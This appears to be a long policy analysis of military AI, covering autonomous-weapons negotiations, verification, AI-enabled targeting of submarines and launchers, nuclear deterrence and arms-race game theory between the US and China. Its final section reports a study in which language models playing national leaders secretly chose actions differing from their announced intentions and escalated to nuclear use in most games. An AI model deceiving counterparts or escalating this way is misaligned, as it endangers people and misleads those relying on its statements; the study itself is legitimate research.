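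The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol in their joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure. Delegates then argued overnight about a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

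They gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument.

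The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a protocol that all the others want. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use, but it wouldn't bind the states with the largest programmes.

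### Checking a software setting

An inspector can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but can't tell from a photograph whether a drone needs its operator's approval to attack. Two drones with the same camera, computer and explosive may differ in this respect by only one line in a settings file.

An inspector could check a weapon's software by computing its digital fingerprint and comparing it with that of an approved version, but the owner could load another version within minutes of the inspector's departure. States are also reluctant to let foreigners study their weapons' software, since it could reveal how to jam or deceive the weapons.

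Inspectors would first have to agree on what to look for, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as the weapon system. If one program finds a target, another ranks it and a third assigns a drone, an inspector who examines only the drone may take it for an ordinary remote-controlled weapon.

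Evidence after an attack is rarely conclusive either. If a drone hit one vehicle among several while its radio was completely jammed, nobody could have approved the strike at that moment, but an operator might have chosen the vehicle before the link failed. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

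Records could settle more cases if drones digitally signed each log entry, so that investigators would notice any later changes. The state that owns the drone would still have to hand over the log. The log would also need to record what the operator saw and for how long, because otherwise a one-second approval would look much like one that followed ten minutes of checking.

Suppliers can check their records for forbidden uses by ordinary customers, but they may see little or nothing of how a model is used on a classified network. There they have to rely on the customer's word, staff with security clearances, or refusals trained into the model. Trained refusals work without monitoring, but the D.C. Circuit's majority counted restrictions of that kind as evidence for the designation.

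## From capability to military advantage

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, claims in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a large enough lead in frontier models would let one state defeat any other, and he uses this claim to argue for a coalition of democracies. He imagines AI systems that do the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He suggests that an opposing country with no such systems, or with systems three years older, could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.

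OpenAI's contribution is more cautious. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures and found that none was confident of predicting the outcome. They expect the largest effects to come from scientific discovery, planning and situational awareness (the ability to perceive, understand and anticipate events) rather than from any particular weapon. Both companies sell models to governments, so neither is a neutral judge of how much those models matter.

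The argument for decisive superiority has five steps:

1. One state gains a clear lead in frontier models and runs them in very large numbers.
2. The models speed up its weapons research, intelligence work and planning.
3. Its armed forces turn the results into working equipment before the rival does.
4. The rival's countermeasures fail or come too late.
5. The rival's nuclear weapons no longer protect it.

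In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A state with a far smaller advantage could still win a border war.

### How much faster research could go

About five centuries separate medieval swordsmen from the Marines of 1944. To open an equal gap in three years, AI would have to make military technology advance about 170 times as fast as it did over those centuries. The Marines also relied on steel mills, fuel, ships and months of training, which research alone would not have given the swordsmen.

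Pruet and colleagues use a smaller factor in a thought experiment about submarines. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, a century of progress would happen by 2040. The US Navy expects its new Columbia-class missile submarines to serve until late in the century, so they would face sensors that the submarines' planners had not anticipated.

Even a tenfold gain in research speed is hard to reach, because AI cannot speed up every part of a project. Suppose it does half the work ten times as fast, while the other half, such as building prototypes and testing them at sea, takes as long as before. The project then takes 55 per cent of the original time, so research is only 1.8 times as fast. If AI does nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast, research is a little over five times as fast.

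The gain should be largest where ideas are cheap to test. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares two ways of looking for a new method of factoring large numbers. Six mathematicians, at $20,000 a month each, would cost $1.44 million a year and might produce one promising idea. The paper estimates that AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, the AI would be the better buy even if each of its ideas were about one five-millionth as likely to work.

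Real results have cost more than that. The attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES each took about $100,000 in model use. Cryptanalysis is still a favourable case, because a computer can test an attack on a miniature cipher. A navy needs a ship, a submarine and suitable weather to test a new way of detecting submarines.

Generous and colleagues also cite past leaps. AI models identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. But before a predicted compound can become a stealth coating, somebody has to make it, test it and find a way to produce it by the tonne. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that measurements of AI's effect on science are scarce. Jason Pruet is an author of both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between papers with no shared author.

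### Planning ahead and guessing secrets

A planner's horizon is the number of successive decisions whose consequences it can predict reliably. Suppose a retreating army lures its opponent forward, and the opponent's supplies fail only at the sixth decision. A planner that can look five decisions ahead walks into the trap, while one that can look six ahead avoids it. Pruet and colleagues conclude that a small improvement in models could produce a sudden change in results.

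Looking ahead works best in a game with known rules. In war, if each prediction has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, all six predictions in a chain will be right only 53 per cent of the time. Looking further ahead is of little use to a commander with poor information.

Whether a small lead can be decisive depends on how smoothly capabilities grow. A state slightly behind in models is only slightly behind in power if capabilities improve gradually, but if they jump at certain thresholds, the first state to cross one may gain a great deal before anyone follows. Pruet and colleagues leave the question open and describe an intermediate case of "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in narrow areas. AI so far looks most like this intermediate case. The models that find new flaws in cryptographic software still fail to locate most ships in a radar image.

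Models may also uncover secrets without stealing them. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but academics found it independently within a few years. A good enough model might rediscover other secret methods in the same way, and a force can do little to prevent this when the secret is a mathematical fact. A model might also infer plans from routine behaviour, a danger that Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, raised in an interview for OpenAI's paper. A force can protect itself against this by varying its routines at random, since even a perfect forecaster cannot predict random choices.

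### How the three capabilities work together

A missile launcher that leaves a known base at 40 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 80 kilometres of it after two hours, an area of about 20,000 square kilometres. The six quadcopters in the earlier search example covered 2.4 square kilometres in 13 minutes. At that rate, an attacker would need about 50,000 drones to search the whole area in the same time.

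Sensor fusion reduces the area where the launcher could be. If software matches a radar return from 15 minutes ago with the launcher, that area falls to 314 square kilometres, which about 800 drones can search. If a decrypted order then shows which road the launcher is on, the area falls to a strip 10 kilometres long and 1 kilometre wide, and 25 drones are enough. Their pictures go back into the fusion software and improve the next estimate. The launcher keeps moving during the search, so the real numbers would be higher, but the proportions show why planners worry more about the combination than about any one capability.

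Combining sensor fusion, codebreaking and drone swarms also creates more ways to fail. If the attacker needs all three, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of working, the attack has a 34 per cent chance of working. A crew that suspects the attacker is reading its messages can send a false order and park a decoy on the road named in the order.

### What the defender gains

All three capabilities also help a state under attack. An invader has to gather troops, fuel and bridging equipment near the border, where fused satellite and radio data can reveal them weeks in advance. Codebreaking can expose the invasion plan, and the defender can use models to find flaws in its own encryption in time to repair them. Cheap drones let a small army watch and hold a long front, and interceptors can stop part of an incoming swarm.

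AI may help militaries hide as much as it helps them find things. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence paper, sums up AI's near-term value in war as "find and fool". Machine learning picks hidden objects out of clutter faster and better than people, but an opponent can fool it in many ways.

Amodei replies in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that countermeasures will work only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. Without it, the defender could not match the quality or quantity of the attacker's drones. He describes millions or billions of coordinated armed drones as a possible "unbeatable army". His reply is convincing for contests between drone fleets or between hackers, but less so for concealment, because a net over a road costs the same whatever AI models the other side has.

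*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) lists many ways to attack an AI-enabled force, including jamming or deceiving its sensors, corrupting its training data, cutting its data links and damaging its data centres. The study drew on interviews and an expert workshop, and found that people remain the weakest part of such systems because an opponent can trick them into giving up access. An opponent can do all of this without a model as good as the force's own, though a better model would probably help.

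Greater numbers can also make up for lower quality. MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* presents a RAND report on how AI could affect the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and cyber attack and defence. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes one of the report's examples, in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller fleet of better ones.

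The example uses a model from the First World War, evidently Frederick Lanchester's square law. Each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it, and the calculation gives:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

By this rule, 950 simple drones would match 475 that are four times as effective. If a lead in AI doubled the effectiveness of every drone, a rival could offset it with 41 per cent more drones. The rule assumes that every drone can reach every enemy, which is seldom true over a wide front, so it exaggerates the value of numbers when forces meet in small groups.

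### Factories, electricity and tests

Even if ten million virtual engineers could redesign a drone overnight, factories would still have to produce the motors, batteries and explosives. A billion small drones with 50-watt-hour batteries would need 50 gigawatt-hours of cells, only a few per cent of the world's yearly output. China makes most of the world's battery cells and small drones, which could limit the military advantage the United States gains from a lead in AI models.

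The virtual engineers also need electricity. Suppose eight chips that draw a kilowatt each can run 100 copies of a model at once. A hundred million copies would then use 8 gigawatts before cooling, the output of about eight large nuclear reactors. In peacetime, most of that capacity would serve paying customers. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much model output a country can sustain and how quickly it could redirect that capacity in an emergency. A state with fewer data centres might do better in a short crisis if it could put them to military use within days.

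Tests are slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Engineers learn how a battery ages in the cold by leaving it there, although simulation can reduce the number of trials. Crews have to practise with new equipment, and commanders have to learn when not to trust it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that assimilating a technology matters more than the technology itself, and compared the armed forces to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

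Secrecy adds further delay. A classified network needs its own approved computers and cleared staff, and a discovery made there may never reach engineers elsewhere who could use it. In 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for much of its most consequential defence work. Several of these models have since reached its classified networks. Replacing Claude there still took more than six months, even though it only meant changing software on systems already in use.

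### The lead in the field

Armed forces fight with what they have in service, so the lead that matters is:

lead in the field = lead in models + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

Fielding time is the delay between having a model and having equipment in service that uses it. Suppose the leader is 4 months ahead in models but needs 24 months to field a new capability, while its rival needs 18. The leader gets the model in month 0 and the equipment in month 24. The rival gets an equal model in month 4 and the equipment in month 22. The leader's 4-month lead in models becomes a 2-month lag in the field (4 + 18 − 24 = −2).

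These figures are invented, and estimates of the real gap between American and Chinese models vary. But under the formula, cutting six months from procurement is worth as much as adding six months to the lead in models. The result also depends heavily on the size of that lead. With Amodei's three-year lead, the same leader would be 30 months ahead in the field.

If models start to speed up their own development, the leader's advantage may grow, as Amodei fears. Suppose both states follow the same accelerating path, with the rival 4 months behind. When progress becomes ten times as fast, those 4 months contain 40 months of progress at the old pace, more than the three years in Amodei's comparison. But the progress lost to slow fielding also grows tenfold. The leader in the example would still be 2 months behind in the field, which would now equal 20 months of progress at the old pace. To benefit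 from the acceleration, it would have to field equipment faster as well.

A short lead in AI models is small compared with the length of a major weapons programme. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020, with completion planned for 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues. In a ten-year programme, a rival that works 5 per cent faster finishes about six months sooner. Installing new software on existing equipment takes far less time, so a lead in models should bring military advantages first in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and the control of drones already in service.

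China may have an advantage in fielding military AI. Its policy of military-civil fusion ties civilian AI companies to the armed forces, and Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. The Belfer Center group considers it plausible that this brings new research into military use more efficiently, but it does not measure how long this takes. American forces, however, have experience using Maven in a war. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence (2026)* counts the quality of governance and regulation as a source of military strength, alongside the usual talent, data and computing power.

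### Why nuclear weapons limit the advantage

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive a first attack and be used to retaliate. As long as a state has one, a rival with much better AI cannot try to conquer it without risking its own cities. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani give Russia as an example. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can put only limited pressure on Russia over matters that Moscow considers vital.

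They describe three ways to defeat a second-strike force: destroy every weapon at once, cut the links between leaders and their forces, or shoot down the missiles sent in reply. Destroying every weapon leaves almost no room for error. Suppose a state has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 110 only 33 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, the figure is 90 per cent, which leaves a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation.

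In practice, the chances of finding each submarine are linked. A new sensor that exposes one submarine may expose all of the same type, which helps the attacker, but a decoy that fools the sensor once may fool it every time, and then the whole attack fails.

Amodei also questions whether a state would use nuclear weapons to stop a drone swarm at all. An attacker might bet that it wouldn't. Kunertova's workshop gives this some support. Participants considered how NATO should respond to a large AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region, and judged it politically unacceptable to disable the drones' electronics with a nuclear burst over NATO territory. But they were discussing how to repel a single attack. A government that expected to lose its whole country might decide differently, and an attacker couldn't be sure in advance.

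### Finding submarines

Radar cannot detect a submerged submarine, because seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance. Low-frequency sound travels much further, but layers of warm and cold water bend it, and ships, waves and animals add noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that two can collide before either crew notices the other.

AI could help by combining faint signals that mean little on their own, such as sounds, slight wakes on satellite radar images and the small disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Pruet and colleagues suggest that better superconductors might make magnetic detectors much more sensitive, though nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough when they wrote. The magnetic disturbance also weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector 1,000 times as sensitive reaches only ten times as far.

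A longer detection range would reduce the number of magnetic detectors a navy needs. A detector with a range of 1 kilometre covers about 3 square kilometres, so a navy would need around 3 million of them to watch 10 million square kilometres of ocean. At a range of 10 kilometres, it would need about 32,000, which a rich state could conceivably build. But a more sensitive detector also picks up more natural magnetic noise, and the navy would have to power the detectors, collect their data and protect them from sabotage.

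Specialists disagree about whether submarines will be able to stay hidden. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar offers a real improvement, and a gradual one. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, argued from first principles that submarines might one day be unable to avoid detection. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Sanchez assesses the near term and Bradbury and colleagues consider a later period. Sanchez's study is more useful for decisions about AI in the next few years, but the longer forecast matters for submarines ordered today, which will still be in service in that later period.

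Cote (2019) points out that how well a submarine can hide depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines sail straight into the open ocean. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that sensors and underwater drones can protect missile submarines as well as threaten them. Russia and China can use such equipment to guard the waters near home where their submarines patrol. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

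### Finding mobile launchers

Launchers on land are probably easier for AI to find. Satellites photograph roads regularly, and states can train image-recognition models on their many pictures of launchers from military parades. Unclassified studies usually assume that the attacker then covers the whole area where a launcher might be with nuclear warheads, so narrowing that area saves warheads as well as time.

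Launcher crews have cheap countermeasures. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In that time, a launcher moving at 30 kilometres per hour can reach any point in an area of about 700 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres per hour, the area is about 2,800 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the speed. Crews can also move at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels and put nets over roads. Decoys force the attacker to track and strike more vehicles. If each of 100 launchers has nine convincing decoys, the attacker faces 1,000 targets.

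Research might advance too quickly for these measures to keep up. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s. Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024) agrees that new technologies could together allow constant tracking of submarines, launchers and bombers, but notes that they can also improve deception, communications and attack warning. An attacker would need the new sensors, enough weapons and a working plan before the other side made even simple changes.

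### Missile defence and command networks

An attacker that missed a few missiles could try to shoot them down after launch. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. If only one fully loaded submarine escaped and the defence stopped 90 per cent of its warheads, 20 would still arrive. AI can help to tell warheads from decoys and predict their paths, but the attacker would still need enough interceptors in the right places, and decoys are much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy puts the cost of a proposed American system at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

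Cyberattacks on command networks are the least predictable danger. Frontier models are already good at finding software flaws, and nobody outside these networks knows how many flaws the networks contain. Amodei fears an attack on the satellites that detect missile launches, or attempts to manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons. The United States has more than 150 separate nuclear command systems, and some states have bunkers 700 metres underground, so a single intrusion is unlikely to disable every system, but it might delay a response long enough to matter. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, so cutting every link to London may not prevent retaliation.

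An attacker cannot rehearse these operations on the real target. Testing malware on a copy of the network shows only how it works on that copy, and a trial on the real network could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether an American president would trust an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A leader who acted on that report would risk whole cities by relying on a system that had never been used for this task.

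### Why fear of exposure is dangerous

A state may act on the fear that its weapons are exposed even when they are not. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. That confidence is hard to restore because inspectors can count missiles, but a breakthrough in processing sonar data might happen inside a data centre and be invisible from outside. A state that is behind therefore cannot rule out a breakthrough, even if its rival hasn't made one, because the rival has no way to prove that.

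A worried government can build more warheads, keep its missiles ready to fire, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, lists arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times among the likely results even if deterrence survives. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, but a policy of launching on warning would leave less time for such judgment.

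Intrusions into command networks add to the danger because the defender can seldom tell whether an intruder is gathering information or preparing to disable the system, and so could mistake spying for the start of an attack.

Some responses are much safer than others. Quieter submarines, more decoys and backup radio links make retaliation more certain without shortening the time leaders have to decide. But they take years to build, whereas a government can put its missiles on higher alert within hours.

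## Why states race

A state that fears a rival's breakthrough in AI can respond by seeking one of its own, which gives the rival the same reason to be afraid. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and both end up spending more without becoming safer. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Military AI makes the two hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in a navy's own software can also find them in a rival's.

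On the American side, Generous and colleagues want the national laboratories to use AI on a large scale to look for new threats to American security, because nobody can know what 100,000 AI agents would discover without trying it. They also suggest preparing many ways to retaliate, including options the United States developed but chose not to deploy. They aim to preserve deterrence but concede that this "could invite a destabilizing arms race". A Chinese planner who read the proposal would have to assume that the search might also turn up ways to disable Chinese forces.

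A state can also try to hold its rival back. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) describe a cycle in which each side expands its supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while trying to damage the other's. They cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as a direct example. Their model is a causal diagram that uses no data, so it can't show how strong the cycle is.

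### A race as a two-player game

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their military AI or race. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A's score comes first in each cell:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

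*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds this structure in the usual argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paper disputes that argument, partly on the grounds that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. The table omits this effect because it treats B's choice as unaffected by A's.

Restraint can last if the states face the same choice every year and can see what the other did. Suppose each restrains until the other races, and then races forever. A state that breaks the arrangement gains 1 point in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later year (2 instead of 3). If it values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, breaking the arrangement doesn't pay when:

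δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 0.5

A state that cares about next year at least half as much as this year will therefore keep to the arrangement. The arrangement fails if cheating is hard to detect, or if a single year's lead is enough to win for good. So believing that a lead would be decisive is dangerous, even if the belief is wrong.

### When an uncontrolled system harms both

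The answer can change if a state in a hurry might lose control of its AI and harm everyone. Suppose such a disaster would cost each state 20 points, and that its probability is 10 per cent if one state races and 30 per cent if both do. The expected cost to each state is then 2 points with one racer and 6 with two:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | −4, −4 |

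A now does better by restraining whatever B does, scoring 3 rather than 2 if B restrains and −1 rather than −4 if B races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. In its model, the winner gains so much that rivals keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. This can happen in the example if the chance of disaster is 30 per cent whether one state races or both do. If B races, A bears the 6-point loss whatever it does, so it races, because racing gives it −4 and restraint −5. A disaster ten times as bad wouldn't change that choice, because it would lower both figures equally. A would restrain only if it trusted B to do the same.

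The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much danger a second state adds by racing, which nobody has measured. It also depends on what governments believe, since one that trusts its own engineers and fears only the other side's will see little danger in joining the race.

### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman let each competitor choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

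score = c − s

The winner's safety level determines how likely it is to avoid disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

Suppose two teams are racing, each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and a team's safety level is its probability of avoiding a disaster. Both know that one team leads by 0.3. The trailing team can cut its safety level to zero, so the leader can be sure of winning only if its own is at most 0.3. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With a lead of only 0.05, it is 95 per cent. If the teams were less hostile, and each valued a rival's safe victory at half its own, the leader could keep a safety level of twice its lead.

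Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both teams know both figures, the lead averages one-third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67 per cent.

If neither team knows any of the figures, two equally cautious teams each win half the time. A team that cuts its safety, s, by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by about d, a gain of d × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, a loss of d × 0.5. The two effects balance at s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

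Companies publish test scores and states spy on each other, so real competitors know roughly where they stand. The worst case in this model is a close race in which the teams know each other's positions. Secrecy would be a poor remedy, however, because states can't check that a rival is keeping an agreement if they know nothing about its progress. The model leaves out agreements and treats each team's capability as fixed.

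### American, Chinese and Russian aims

American policy mostly follows the logic of the table without a disaster. The White House titled its 2025 strategy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and in it President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth told his department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully behave as intended. The fiscal year 2026 budget request is consistent with these statements, with $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI systems.

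China's 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xi Jinping has urged the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to speed up "intelligentization", the development of AI and other new technologies for future conflicts, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report also says China's leaders believe the PLA can match American forces and eventually surpass them. Yet in a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, Beijing urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The two positions are compatible if China means only to catch up, but American planners have to prepare for the possibility that it will try to go further.

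In 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He also said that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. Russia has since fallen far behind in frontier models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. Russia can still run open-weight models and build many drones, and it has opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

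### What the Chinese armed forces buy

Chinese leaders have tried to connect civilian and military industry since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi has made central to defence policy, also opens military contracts to civilian firms.

McFaul and colleagues examined 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The purchases ranged from language models to autonomous vehicles and logistics software. Of the 1,560 winners, 338 won at least two contracts, and almost three-quarters of those were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But the newcomers have not replaced the old suppliers. Of the 15 most successful bidders, 11 were state-owned firms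 or research institutions with defence ties.

The 2,090 notices that included a value add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. This total can't be compared with the American budget request, because the notices leave out classified purchases and cover only a small part of Chinese procurement. The number of notices rose by about 20 per cent, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the report gives the increase as 16 per cent. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion caused the wide participation. Many of the companies without declared state ownership almost certainly have informal ties to the state.

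*China's Military AI Wish List*, a companion study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined the PLA's requests for proposals and found that the PLA wants AI in every domain, including software that combines sensor data and helps commanders make decisions. The PLA may never get some of what it requested.

Commercial language models are part of the race. Private companies are the leading suppliers of DeepSeek-based tools to the PLA, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Much of the evidence comes from Chinese military research on how the models could be used, though some pilots have begun. Anthropic goes further, saying the PLA has deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles.

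Generous and colleagues contrast the close ties between Chinese AI companies and the PLA with the American situation, and call for closer partnerships in the United States. A Chinese official could in turn cite GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, as a reason to speed up military-civil fusion.

### How far apart the models are

Anthropic cites estimates that the best American models are "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, but calls these estimates uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Epoch's index measures general ability by combining scores from many tests. An average over several years can't show whether the gap grew or shrank during 2026.

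Chinese and American models have had mixed results on tasks with military uses. In the tests described earlier, one Chinese model beat its American rival at answering questions about radar scenes but not at locating objects, and another trailed the best American model in cryptanalysis. Nobody can convert such scores into an estimate of how many months one country is ahead of the other.

The gap in computing power looks much larger. According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei's chips will supply 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures compare production, but Chinese laboratories also use American chips. Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on them in South-East Asian data centres, according to press reports that Anthropic cites. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have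 about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but only if it tightened its restrictions.

A state can lose a lead of several months if it is slow to field what it develops, but Anthropic expects a state to field new abilities in targeting, hacking or swarm control within weeks. That is plausible for a hacking tool that runs in a data centre, but less so for weapons.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

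In Anthropic's preferred scenario, the United States and its allies tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, their lead deters aggression, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate on safety.

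In the other scenario, the controls stay leaky or loosen, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster than the United States, sells cheap AI systems around the world and hacks further into other countries' infrastructure. Anthropic also warns that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper safety tests.

The Armstrong model supports that warning, since a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions, though it may not choose to. Anthropic says little about how Beijing would react as the gap widened. A government that expects to fall permanently behind has a strong reason to spend more, steal more or sabotage its rival before the gap becomes too large. Neither scenario includes negotiated limits on both sides, or an American laboratory that leads by two years and loses control of its own system.

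Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would hold back cheaper competitors, protect its models from imitation and promote American AI abroad. Its claims may still be true, but this interest makes it important to know which ones others can check. Outsiders can estimate chip production, and federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, though charges aren't proof. It is harder to verify how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models, and the American companies that report it would benefit from a crackdown. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media call export controls futile in order to influence American policy, and readers can reasonably be as suspicious of Anthropic's own claims.

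### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Advisers who use language models to interpret a rival's moves could ease or worsen the security dilemma. Researchers have begun to study this by having models play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other and copies of themselves.

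In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

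| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

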